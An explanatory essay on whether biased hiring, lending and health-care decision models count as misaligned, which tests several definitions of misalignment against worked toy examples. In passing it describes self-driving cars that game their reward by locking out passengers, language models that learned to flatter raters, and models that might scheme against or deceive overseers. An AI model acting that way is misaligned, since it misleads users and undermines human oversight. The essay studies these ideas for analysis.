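# Is a biased decision model misaligned? Spurious correlations in lending, hiring and sentencing as an alignment question

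## The question, and three ways a decision model goes wrong

A decision model is a trained statistical model whose score or recommendation helps an organisation decide how to treat a person. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers to sort candidates. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) describes employers adopting these models throughout recruitment.

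Some of these models treat women, Black defendants or people from poorer districts worse because of cues that should not count. Researchers disagree about whether that makes a model *misaligned*, which in AI safety means that what a system pursues or does doesn't match what the relevant people intend. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) say in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that fairness and bias problems "are fundamentally alignment problems". They define an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. A hiring model that sorts by gender when people wanted it to sort by ability fits that definition.

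Critics of calling a biased model misaligned disagree about whether the word overstates the problem or understates it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, argues that it overstates it, because bias is a bounded problem, whereas alignment has to deal with systems that might take nearly any action, most of them unrelated to discrimination. Other critics think the word makes bias seem smaller than it is. Abeba Birhane, in her entry on algorithmic bias for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that alignment research mostly leaves aside normative questions, such as what human values are. *What is 'AI alignment'?*, an article in The Conversation, argues that the alignment framing is speculative and overlooks harms AI systems already cause. It doesn't help that the fields of AI safety and AI ethics have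 little contact. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two literatures.

But much of the disagreement comes from the word "bias." It covers failures introduced at different stages of building a model, and fixing one may not fix another.

### Building a decision model

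*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg et al., 2019) describes how a firm builds a hiring model. The firm collects past cases in a table with one row per worker. Most columns hold *features*, facts available when the person applied, such as schooling or work history. Another column holds the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. A training procedure searches for the rule that best predicts the label from the features. The firm checks this rule on a hold-out set of past cases kept out of training before using it on new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

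Humans shape a decision model mainly by choosing the cases, the candidate features and above all the label. They do rather little in the search step that follows, though that is the step people tend to worry about. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if left-handed police officers perform like right-handed ones, the data will show no difference and handedness will drop out of the rule.

The label stands in for the *target*, which is what the decision is about. If a police department wants good officers but picks arrests as the label, it will get people who are good at making arrests, and perhaps pass over those who build rapport with the community. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know about creditworthiness and predicts the chance of a missed payment. Even then, *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out, creditors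 must choose how many months of missed payments count as default.

Often the best label is missing for most of the people in the data. In the résumé data behind *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), 48,719 people applied before 2018 and the firm interviewed 2,617 of them, about 5%. Only those 2,617 have an observed outcome. Modelers commonly get around this by predicting the recruiter's decision to interview instead, or by recording everyone who got no interview as a failure. Both methods give every applicant a label, but that label reflects the recruiters' past judgement.

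Training also needs a *loss*, a number for how bad each kind of mistake is. The *Classification* chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook sets out the mathematics. Let r(x) be the probability of a good outcome among people with features x. Suppose a bad hire has loss *a* and a missed good one has loss *b*. Accepting someone then has an expected loss of a(1 − r) and rejecting them has an expected loss of br, so the firm should accept when r is greater than a/(a + b). This threshold is 1/2 when the two losses are equal. Consequences left out of the loss have no effect on the result.

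### The college case

Suppose a firm wants a model to screen résumés. It has records of 1,000 past applicants, all of whom it hired, and 500 of them were good performers. A certain college appears on the résumés of 90% of the good performers and 10% of the poor ones. The firm also gave everyone a skills test, which 80% of the good performers and 20% of the poor ones passed.

The rule "accept anyone from the college" accepts 450 good performers and rejects 450 poor ones, so it is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, or 90%. The rule "accept anyone who passed the test" is right in 400 + 400 = 800 cases, or 80%. A procedure that minimises errors will choose the college rule.

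Even with both features, the best rule makes the same decisions as the college rule alone. Suppose that, among good performers and among poor ones, test results don't depend on college. For a graduate of the college who failed the test, the odds of being a good performer are 9 × 1/4, or 2.25 to 1, so the model accepts. For someone from elsewhere who passed, the odds are 1/9 × 4, or about 0.44 to 1, so the model rejects.

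Suppose the college adds nothing to anyone's ability. Its name on a résumé predicted ability only because the firm's recruiters visited every spring and hand-picked the ablest students, while everyone else answered an advertisement. Then the firm stops the visits and recruits nationwide, and now 10% of good candidates and 10% of poor ones attended the college. Of the next 1,000 applicants, half of them good, the college rule accepts 50 good and 50 poor. Its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance, and it rejects 450 of the 500 good applicants. About 360 of those 450 would have passed the skills test, which on its own is still right 80% of the time.

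The firm's own checks would have given no warning, because the model also scores about 90% on a hold-out set from the same 1,000 records. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such a rule a *shortcut*, meaning one that scores well on data like the training data and badly on data that differ systematically. They argue that no one can tell from the training data alone which rule the designers had in mind. Kleinberg and colleagues note in a footnote that prediction works only as far as the process that produced the old data also produces the new, an assumption they find plausible for yesterday's and tomorrow's credit card applicants.

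### Biased ratings and long commutes

Even without the college, the model can go wrong because of its label. The firm never measured performance directly; it used managers' ratings. Suppose 200 of the 500 good performers are women, managers rated 100 of these women as poor, and every other rating is fair. A model that predicts every rating correctly will score 100% on the hold-out set, but it will be wrong about 100 people in 1,000, all of them capable women.

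This is *label choice bias*, systematic error that arises because the label differs from the target, however well the model predicts the label. More data won't fix it, and a better model only copies the managers more closely. *Algorithmic Bias*, a University of Illinois course text, describes how the managers' bias arises. People hire those they know or who remind them of people they like, and the training data record the result. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds that biased outcome variables produce similar dynamics in lending, hiring and housing.

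Kleinberg and colleagues give a harder example, in which a firm's hostile workplace has lowered the output of the women it hired. The records are accurate, but a model trained on them can only predict how women will do at this workplace, not how they would do at a better one. The label is biased if the target is what an applicant is capable of, but not if the target is what she would produce at the firm as it stands. The firm can't learn from the data which target it ought to care about.

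In the last version of the story, the label is accurate and the cue keeps predicting it. The firm wants staff who stay for two years, and its records of who stayed are correct. Long commutes wear people down, so only 60% of the 300 applicants who live more than an hour away would stay, compared with 80% of the rest. The firm gains 1 unit from a worker who stays and loses 3 from one who leaves, which puts the threshold for hiring at 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The model therefore rejects all 300. This is correct for the firm, since hiring them would gain it 180 units and lose it 360. But the calculation doesn't count the loss to the 180 people who would have stayed and don't get the job.

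That loss may also fall unevenly. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a firm treats "rarely late" as the sign of a good employee. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, they score worse on this measure, even where they outperform colleagues in other respects. Passi and Barocas (2019) observe in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that an employer can sometimes find another target variable that serves the business at least as well and produces a smaller disparity, so the firm may not need this model even if it works well for the business.

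### Which of these is a spurious correlation?

People call all three spurious correlations. In the strict sense only the college case is one.

Statisticians call a correlation between two variables spurious when it comes from chance or from a third variable that drives both, rather than from one causing the other. A common test is to imagine changing one variable and ask whether the other would change too. Sending a student to the feeder college would not, by assumption, improve her work, because the recruiters' selection created the link between the two. Changing what a biased manager believes about a worker's sex would change the rating, so the link between gender and the label is causal, and the problem is that the label is the wrong thing to predict. Moving a commuter next door to the office would make him more likely to stay, so that link is also causal.

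Read strictly, though, the causal definition also makes the skills test a spurious predictor. Coaching someone through the test wouldn't make them better at the job, since an underlying skill produces both the pass and the performance. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give a similar case. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide are correlated because the phase of the moon drives both, so the correlation is technically spurious, yet it is stable and useful. A better working definition is that a spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but does not reflect the relation the decision is about, and so may fail in use. By this definition, the skills test is not spurious, because it reflects the skill the firm wants to know about, but the college is, because it reflected the recruiters' travel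 plans.

Machine learning researchers mostly use "spurious" more loosely still. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that used a causal definition. In far more, a correlation counted as spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or wouldn't be used by a human (53), and some papers gave more than one of these reasons. All three cases therefore get the same name, since the college cue fails to generalise, gender is irrelevant to how well the women work, and the commute rule does harm. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, begins from the statistical definition and then formalises a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the class label. This can only mean non-predictive outside the training data, because the cue may predict very well inside it.

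The loose usage matters in practice because someone who hears "spurious correlation" will test the model on new kinds of data. Such a test immediately exposes the college rule, but it won't reveal a problem with the other two models as long as managers keep rating as before and long commutes keep driving people away. Geirhos and colleagues avoid this looseness by linking some but not all problems of unfair decision-making to shortcuts.

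### Deleting the protected trait

Removing a protected trait from the data, such as gender in the ratings case, rarely works because other features carry the same information. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of race in the United States, where segregation ties it closely to neighbourhood and high school. A course from MIT OpenCourseWare lists college attended and hometown among the résumé items that can also reveal a protected trait. Such a feature is called a *proxy variable* for the trait.

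Many weak proxies can together reveal a person's gender. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female when they wrote, too small to classify anyone by. Suppose each of a set of items points to the right gender 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote over 25 such items is right about 85% of the time, and over 101 items about 98%. Real résumé items are not fully independent, so accuracy will rise more slowly as items are added.

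In the ratings case, the firm deletes the gender column and trains again. The managers' ratings are still lower for women, so features correlated with being a woman still predict a low rating, and training gives them weight. With enough features, the new model can be practically equivalent to the old one. Geirhos and colleagues cite a recruiting tool at Amazon that picked up gender from the names of all-women colleges. A model may therefore depend on a trait that isn't among its inputs, and one can't rule this out by reading the list of inputs.

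### Where alignment comes in

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Designers cannot give a model their intentions directly, so they give it data, a label and a loss, and the training procedure optimises for those. Definitions of alignment differ over whose wants count, and over whether a system must have the right goal or only behave well. Writers connect biased decision models to alignment in three ways. The first is *specification*, which means stating what is wanted in a form that a machine can optimise. The firm's data and loss never ruled out hiring by college, though the firm would have ruled it out if asked. The second is the *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that designers optimise in place of the intended one, as the managers' ratings replaced performance. (It differs from a proxy variable, which is an input to the model and not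 what the model is trained to predict or achieve.) The third is the *externality*, a harm that falls on people other than the operator, the firm or agency that runs the model. The 180 rejected commuters suffer such a harm. The model that rejected them does what its operator wants, so it can count as misaligned only if the applicants are among the people whose wants matter.

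## What different definitions of misalignment say about a biased model

Rejecting the 180 commuters makes a model misaligned only if their interests count, and definitions of misalignment differ on whether they do. Definitions also differ on what to compare with people's wishes: the objective used in training, the goals the system ends up with, its behaviour, or its effect on society. The college, ratings and commute models are useful test cases because each goes wrong in a different way. For simplicity, we assume that the firm designed its model and runs it, so "designer" and "operator" mean the same people.

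### Counting everyone's welfare

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives the broadest definition. It compares a system's reward function, its numerical measure of success, with the welfare of the "relevant humans", meaning the designer, the user and anyone else the system affects. In a decision model, the loss serves as the reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why the two differ by comparing a reward function to a contract. Someone who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't expect to owe them if a hurricane destroys the crop, even though the contract never mentions hurricanes. The firm's data and loss likewise never covered the end of the recruiting visits, so the college model is misaligned. The ratings model is misaligned because it optimised for managers' opinions instead of the performance the firm valued. The commute model is misaligned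 because its loss leaves out the applicants.

The commute model is misaligned in this sense even if its decisions are the right ones. Hiring all 300 distant applicants would cost the firm a net 180 units. Suppose a job is worth something to the 180 people who would stay and nothing to the rest. If it is worth more than 1 unit to each of the 180, total welfare is higher when the firm hires everyone, and if it is worth less, total welfare is higher when the firm rejects everyone. The definition compares the loss with people's welfare, and the loss leaves out the applicants' welfare in both cases.

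A definition this broad covers nearly every system, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that, calling misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They cite a result in economics that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own utility. People therefore have to judge collectively which values to pursue, and some will disagree with the outcome. A firm learns little from finding that its hiring model is misaligned in this sense, because any model it might buy instead would be too. It needs to know how badly the model is misaligned, and with whom.

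### Trying, and being able

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "alignment" in a much narrower sense, known as *intent alignment*. A system is aligned with its operator in this sense if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it fails. A human recruiter whose firm tells her to hire able people may believe that the feeder college is a sign of ability. She is aligned with the firm even while she rejects 450 good applicants, because she would drop her rule if she heard that the visits had stopped.

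The college model has no such disposition. It consists of weights on features, and nothing in it represents the firm or the firm's wishes. It is as hard to say that the model is trying to do what the firm wants as to say that it is trying to do something else. We also can't infer from its training to predict ratings that it wants high ratings. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. So we probably can't use intent alignment to classify any of the three models as aligned or misaligned.

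Another definition, which does not refer to motives, calls a system misaligned if it can do what its designers want but does something else, and merely incompetent if it cannot. Applying this definition requires a test of ability, such as making a small change that teaches the system nothing new and seeing whether the wanted behaviour appears.

The college model does well on this test. The version that uses both the college and the skills test can tell stronger applicants from weaker ones. It gives applicants from other colleges odds of about 0.44 to 1 of being good performers if they passed the skills test, and about 0.03 to 1 if they failed. It rejects both groups because it accepts only at even odds or better. If the bar is lowered to 0.3 to 1 and nothing else changes, the model accepts 410 of the 500 good applicants who arrive after the visits end and rejects 360 of the 500 poor ones,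 so it is right 77% of the time instead of 50%.

A stricter version of the definition counts a system as misaligned only if it can recognise when its designers want one behaviour and when they want another. The college model reads one résumé at a time, and nothing on a résumé shows whether recruiters still visit, so the model cannot detect that the bar needs lowering. Under the stricter version, it is incompetent rather than misaligned.

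For the ratings model, a suitable small change is to swap the details on a résumé that reveal the applicant's sex. Suppose the model scores men accurately, and the swap raises a capable woman's score above the threshold. Then the model was able to detect her ability but still scored her too low, which makes it misaligned even under the stricter version. If it can't score men accurately either, it is incompetent. The commute model already does what the firm wants, so there is no failure to classify as misalignment or incompetence.

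### Google DeepMind's "intrinsic reasons"

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. Their first example of misalignment is statistical bias, in the form of decision systems that disproportionately reject loan applications from minority groups. Some of their other examples involve machines that deceive people or seize power. They place statistical bias among the failures of systems without long-term goals, whose misalignment they consider easier to identify and address.

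Shah and colleagues' short definition is that a misaligned system *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent. A loan model doesn't know anything in the ordinary sense, but they use the word very broadly, and a footnote includes cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias. Under their fuller definition, a system is misaligned if it produces harmful outputs for *intrinsic reasons* its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor the system could in principle predict, so the factor must be present in the system or in its training process.

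The system counts as knowing the factor if researchers could train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the factor from the system's internal activity, even if the system can't report the factor itself. Shah and colleagues compare this kind of knowledge to a person's unconscious biases. In the loan example, the suggested intrinsic reason is a part of the model that changes its evaluation based on the applicant's protected status.

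*Extrinsic* reasons lie in the system's surroundings. Suppose an AI system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny, and the harm depends on a fact that nobody gave the system. Shah and colleagues call this a *mistake*. They also describe a medical system that has access only to digital records, in a hospital where staff pass on important information by word of mouth.

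The distinction between mistakes and misalignment matters to Shah and colleagues because the remedies differ. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so making systems more capable does much to prevent them, and careful testing and staged deployment help with the rest. To rule out misalignment, overseers would have to learn everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and check that they still endorse the output given that knowledge. Shah and colleagues call this *informed oversight* and say that nobody yet knows how well it will work.

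The ratings model is misaligned by this definition. Shah and colleagues list incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons, and the managers' ratings are an incorrect record of performance. A probe could also find the part of the model that detects an applicant's sex, and the firm would not endorse marking women down.

The commute model isn't misaligned, even if most of the people it rejects belong to one ethnic minority, because the firm fully endorses rejecting people who live far away. The definition therefore covers fewer models than the loan example suggests. If a lender is happy to defend the reason its model disproportionately rejects a minority, the model is not misaligned, whatever else may be wrong with it. Shah and colleagues have a separate heading, *structural risks*, for harms that come from many people or systems interacting and that changing any one of them would not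 have prevented. If every employer in a city refused distant applicants, the result might belong there.

The college model is harder to classify. Its reliance on the college is certainly intrinsic, since anyone who inspects the model will find it. But that reliance caused most of its harm only after the visits stopped, and the résumés and ratings contained no trace of the visits. A perfect probe would show that the model used the college, but not that the college was about to lose its predictive value. The case resembles the joke at the funeral in this respect.

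Suppose the firm had used only the skills test, a cue with nothing wrong with it, and then someone posted the answers online. Everyone passes, the model accepts everyone, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. Shah and colleagues would have to call this a mistake, because the firm endorsed the reason for each decision and the failure came from a change outside the model. The college rule's accuracy also falls to 50% after an outside change. If the college rule is misaligned and the test rule is not, that can only be because the firm would have endorsed relying on the test but not on the college.

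Whether the firm would have endorsed the college rule depends on who was asked. A manager who knew about the recruiters' visits would have objected. A contractor who had only the table of records would have seen how well the college predicted performance, and would probably have approved. Shah and colleagues don't specify whether "would not endorse" refers to designers as they were or to designers who know all the facts. If it means designers as they were, the same model is misaligned if the manager designed it and mistaken if the contractor did. If it means designers who know all the facts, they would reject the college rule, but they would also reject the joke at the funeral, and few failures would still count as mistakes rather than misalignment.

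Shah and colleagues' account of the sources of misalignment suggests that the college model is misaligned. The first source is *specification gaming*, in which the objective or the training data reward something the designers did not want. The second is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad results in new situations. The college rule looks very much like goal misgeneralisation. However, they add that misalignment is a property of the system, so it can be assessed for specific inputs by examining the system alone. Examining the college model reveals its rule, but one has to know about the recruiters to see what is wrong with that rule.

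Perhaps the most workable reading is that the college model is misaligned if its designers or its data had the information needed to reject the rule, and mistaken otherwise. If 20 graduates of the college had answered the advertisement and done no better than anyone else, the records would have contained evidence against the rule. Shah and colleagues say that their categories overlap and leave gaps, so a borderline case doesn't refute the scheme. This case is still awkward, because a cue that works until the world changes is one of the most common meanings of "spurious correlation".

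### Goals and incompetence

One can reasonably object that a résumé screener can't have the wrong goals because it has no goals. It takes in a résumé and returns a number, and it has no plans or preferences about who gets the job. On this view, a screener that rejects a good applicant has simply made an error.

Self-driving cars illustrate the objection. When a car fails to brake for a cyclist at dusk, part of its vision system probably was not robust enough. It is unlikely that the car could have driven safely but did something else. Engineers would respond with better sensors and more training data rather than try to change the car's goals. If a biased screener is like the car, its bias is incompetence and better models will remove it.

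The claim that classifiers have no goals relies on a demanding idea of what a goal is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a less demanding view, that we can legitimately attribute goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict or understand its behaviour. This typically works when a system reaches similar outcomes from many starting points and despite disturbances. For example, assuming that a chess program wants to capture the queen is a good way to predict its moves, whatever is going on inside it.

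In this thin sense, the college model might be said to have acquired the goal of picking people from the college. That goal predicts its decisions both before and after the visits end, whereas a goal of picking able people predicts them only before. Similarly, the ratings model picks people whom managers would rate highly. If a system is misaligned whenever its acquired goals differ from those its designers intended, both of these models are misaligned and the commute model is not.

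Thin goals explain little about the college model. A chess program finds another route to the queen when its opponent blocks the first. The college model does nothing similar. If few of the college's graduates apply, it can't attract more, and we can predict its decisions just as well by saying that it accepts people from the college, without mentioning goals. The objection therefore weakens the case for calling a simple classifier misaligned because of its goals, but it doesn't affect definitions that compare a system's objective, reasons or behaviour with what people want.

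The claim about incompetence is easier to test, because an incompetent system usually fails at something harder than what it manages to do, and a more powerful system usually fails less. Neither is true of the college model. Accepting people who passed the skills test is no harder than accepting people from the college. A weaker model that couldn't read the education section of a résumé would have used the skills test and stayed at 80%, while the stronger model fell to 50%.

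The ratings model, likewise, can reproduce the managers' prejudice against women only if it is capable enough to infer an applicant's sex. A very capable model might even infer that the managers were unfair, but training would still reward it for predicting their ratings rather than correcting them.

Better *information* could have prevented these failures, if the model had known of the recruiters' plans or someone had corrected the ratings. Ability and alignment can't always be separated cleanly, and whether ignorance counts as incompetence is partly a matter of choice. A better model would therefore remove the bias in the college case if "better" means "better informed". It would not remove the bias in the ratings case unless the label changed. In the commute case, a better model would have no error to correct, because the current one already makes the best decision for the firm.

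### Strategic failures

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, argue mathematically that models like these are not misaligned in the sense that matters. They object that existing definitions of misalignment cover every harmful consequence of a technology, however remote, so no technology counts as safe. For example, demand for meat leads farmers to keep more cows, which emit methane. They propose reserving "misalignment" for *strategic* failures, in which a system changes the world in the course of optimising its objective.

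In one thought experiment, a fleet of self-driving cars keeps learning from experience on the road. The cars earn reward for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping close to the legal speed. One day they all stop. The confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at exactly the legal speed. They earn a high reward for this because nobody specified that people should be able to use them.

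Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast this with a system that learns viewers' tastes from records and recommends films. If binge viewing follows, they call the failure *agnostic*, because the system only learned what the world was like, and viewing habits changed after people started using it.

They prove that learning from data, the method behind all three hiring models, is never strategic. Each case is a pair (x, y) of features and a label, drawn from a fixed distribution D. A model h chooses an action h(x) for each case, and training looks for the h with the smallest expected loss, E[ℓ(x, y, h(x))]. A *verifier*, who may be a human, judges whether a sequence of cases is in line with human interests. The distribution is *δ-aligned* if a random sequence passes with probability at least 1 − δ. The verifier sees only the pairs (x, y), not the actions, and h has no influence on which pairs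 come up. So if the distribution was aligned before training, it stays aligned whichever h training picks.

For a hiring model, however, people object to the actions, which are decisions to accept or reject someone. A rule that rejected every woman would pass as easily as a fair rule, because the verifier never sees a rejection. The theorem establishes that training did not teach the model to manipulate the world, but the model could still treat people very badly.

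The theorem's condition may not hold in the ratings case. The managers' ratings are the y in each pair (x, y), so a verifier who objected to unfair ratings would reject the data before any model existed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues grant that a non-strategic system can still do great harm. They attribute such harm to malicious use or to what they call butterfly effects, the unforeseeable consequences of acting in a complex world, and they regard neither as specific to AI. A biased screener doesn't fit either description very well, because the harm to a rejected applicant follows immediately and directly from the output, and nobody has to intend it.

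Their distinction does identify something a simple screener lacks, a tendency to steer the world towards its objective. The screener could develop that tendency if the firm gave it more to do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are most worried about systems that learn first from data and then from experience in the real world, and they consider such systems feasible with the technology of 2020. If the firm rewarded its screener for low staff turnover and let it decide who saw the job advertisement, the screener might learn to keep the advertisement away from anyone with a long commute, and those people would never appear in the applicant data.

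### Three ideals of alignment

Some of this disagreement may arise because people mean different things by alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, observe that "aligned" describes a relation, so anyone who uses the word must decide what they are aligning and with what. They distinguish three ideals that researchers pursue under that name.

*Task reliability* means that a system does what its developers intend. A system is misaligned in this sense to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. The college and ratings models fail this standard, and the commute model meets it.

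*Social judiciousness* concerns both the system and the setting in which people use it. A system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. The ratings model is misaligned because it perpetuates the managers' bias. The commute model is misaligned if the people who live far away are already worse off. Whether the college model is misaligned depends on who can afford to attend the college.

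*Takeover avoidance* is the concern of researchers who fear that future systems will escape human control. A system is misaligned in this sense if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Jha and colleagues mean systems that pursue objectives and may hide them from people. None of the hiring models does that, although one could stretch the quoted words to cover the commute model.

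The table collects the verdicts. It uses the thin sense of "goal", since on a stricter view the models have no goals to judge.

| What the definition compares or requires | College model | Ratings model | Commute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective against the welfare of everyone affected | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Trying to do what the operator wants | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
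| Able to do what the designers want, but does something else | Misaligned, but only incompetent under the stricter version | Misaligned if it judges men well | Not misaligned |
| Acquired goals against intended goals | Misaligned | Misaligned | Not misaligned |
| Harm for intrinsic reasons the designers would not endorse | Depends on what the designers knew | Misaligned | Not misaligned |
| Strategic change to the world during training | Not misaligned | Not misaligned | Not misaligned |
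| Task reliability | Misaligned | Misaligned | Not misaligned |
| Social judiciousness | Depends on who attends the college | Misaligned | Misaligned if it adds to existing disadvantage |
| Takeover avoidance | Not misaligned | Not misaligned | Not misaligned |

The commute model counts as misaligned only under definitions that consider the interests of people outside the firm. Economists have similarly distinguished *direct alignment* with the operator from *social alignment* with everyone affected.

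Jha and colleagues also sort harms by whether they come from *incompetence* or from *misdirected competence*. Fears of a takeover always concern competent systems, because a feeble one couldn't take over. Social harms can come from incompetence or misdirected competence. Jha and colleagues count predictive policing as incompetence when its models learn shallow or biased associations, or when police give the models a practically impossible task. This fits the college model better than the ratings model, because a model that predicts every rating correctly does what it was trained to do and is better described as highly competent at the wrong task.

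Jha and colleagues think that the ideals compete because the two kinds of harm can require opposite remedies. For example, someone worried about misinformation will want to make language models less likely to state falsehoods confidently. But someone worried about a takeover may object unless other safeguards accompany the improvement, because this work could also make a model more aware of its situation and better at scheming against its overseers.

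Jha and colleagues also discuss facial recognition, where the conflict arises in a system closer to a decision model. They relate the racial bias that researchers found in some commercial systems to a lack of diversity in the training data. But IBM, whose software was among those systems, had also tested facial recognition within the New York Police Department. More varied data would make such software more accurate on darker-skinned faces, which could also make it more effective when used against darker-skinned people. Similarly, a model that better predicts who will leave the firm is more reliable at its task, but it may also shut out distant applicants more thoroughly.

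Jha and colleagues go further and argue that if an intervention serves one ideal and harms another, no single ideal can unite them. This does not seem to follow, since crash protection and fuel economy often conflict in the design of a car, yet both are part of what makes a car good. The examples do support the weaker claim that researchers who all say they work on alignment may want opposite changes made to the same system. Nobody knows how often this happens. Jha and colleagues leave open how far work to reduce false statements also increases abilities relevant to scheming, and they accept that some measures, such as filtering training data, may serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of task reliability.

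The ambiguity is already a practical problem for regulators. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent but doesn't distinguish between the ideals when it discusses audits. An auditor might reasonably test a system for demographic bias or for the ability to copy itself to other computers. These tests have almost nothing in common. For the same reason, Jha and colleagues consider Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying research on AI safety and AI ethics premature.

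### Keeping the word for the larger problem

Even if a biased model meets some definition of misalignment, there could be reasons not to call it misaligned. Christiano gave one in a 2022 post, *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. He worried that companies would use alignment techniques to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems". People frustrated by these systems might think alignment meant nothing more than this and turn against all of it, including the effort to prevent a catastrophe.

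This worry applies more to chatbots than to hiring models, but it applies to both. People disagree sharply about what makes a hiring rule fair. If the public came to see alignment as one side's answer to that question, people on the other side might reject alignment as well as the answer. They would not have the same objection to research on preventing machines from deceiving their overseers.

The research could also suffer if people misunderstand its purpose. A method may be designed to detect when a powerful model has given an answer for an unusual internal reason. A reviewer who thinks the method is meant to prevent car crashes may consider it badly designed. Researchers who blur the two purposes may win support, but from people who misunderstand their work.

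Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, responded with what he called "a reply but not an objection". He accepted the risk of a backlash and noted that Christiano favoured developing alignment techniques on existing systems. But he disputed the general notion that work on existential risk has nothing to do with near-term applications, which he said included self-driving cars, recommender systems, and bias, fairness and justice.

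Casper first argues that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, and that anyone with altruistic motives should care about them. This is a good reason to fix a biased hiring model, but it has no bearing on whether the model is misaligned, since a collapsing bridge is also worth fixing and isn't misaligned.

He next argues that lessons from near-term problems can apply to later ones. To deal with discriminatory AI, governments would need laws and precedents that define harm and give people recourse, and the resulting bureaucracy might later slow the release of dangerous systems. Technical lessons could carry over too, at least in the ratings case. Shah and colleagues describe language models that learned to agree with users because human raters rated answers higher when they matched their own views. The labels were flawed there as well, and a method for learning from unreliable raters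 could help with both problems. It would do little for the commuters, because the firm has no reason to count their losses.

Finally, Casper argues that AI safety needs allies. He thinks it clear that the field's neglect of near-term work creates much more hostility than the source Christiano feared, and reports that several sympathetic outsiders told him they felt dismissed. A commenter under his post disagrees, arguing that if the people worth influencing are those who build AI, and they regard researchers on AI bias as scolds, safety researchers would do better to keep their distance from the bias researchers. Both offer only personal impressions as evidence, and the answer could well differ between the engineers who build these systems and the legislators who regulate them.

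## Formal models of optimising the wrong target

The ratings model failed because its label differed from its target. Simple algebra shows that this kind of failure can persist even with unlimited data, accurate records and fully reliable cues.

A health service wants to offer extra care to its sickest patients. It has no direct record of need, so it trains a model to predict medical costs, as one real health-care algorithm did. If a patient has *n* units of need and each unit produces a recorded cost of *c*, the label is *cn*. Here *c* is $1,000 in group A but only $750 in group B, because people in group B find it harder to get treatment. Mullainathan's *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms* gives this reason for the lower costs of Black patients.

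The service enrols anyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000. A patient therefore qualifies when *n* is at least 6,000/*c*, which is 6 in group A and 8 in group B. The service rejects someone in group B with a need of 7 but enrols a healthier person in group A with a need of 6.

This happens even if the model predicts every cost to the dollar. Need causes cost in both groups, so the correlation between need and cost isn't spurious, and the predictions are equally reliable for both groups.

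The model's accuracy produces the disparity. Consider a cruder model that uses a patient's need but not their group or past bills. If half the patients at each level of need belong to each group, its best prediction is $875 per unit of need, and the service enrols everyone with a need above about 6.9. The predictions are wrong for every patient, but the threshold is the same for both groups. If the service adds past bills to the data, the predictions become perfect, and patients in group B have to be two units sicker than those in group A to qualify.

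The service might not notice. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, with needs spread evenly from 0 to 10. The perfect cost model enrols 400 people from group A and 200 from group B, with needs totalling 5,000. Giving the same 600 places to the neediest patients would enrol 300 from each group, with needs totalling 5,100. The cost model therefore gives group B a third fewer places but reduces the total need reached by only 2%. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that bias from mismeasured labels is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

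If the service knew both values of *c*, it could lower the threshold for group B to $4,500. But estimating them requires measuring need in at least some patients, and a service that can do that could train a model to predict need instead.

The same algebra applies to courts, which want to know who will commit a crime but can observe only arrests. Here *c* is the chance that a crime leads to an arrest. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that arrests differ by race even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates. A similar gap can exist between what a person does and what that person prefers. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system that predicts clicks to infer what people like, though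 people often click mindlessly.

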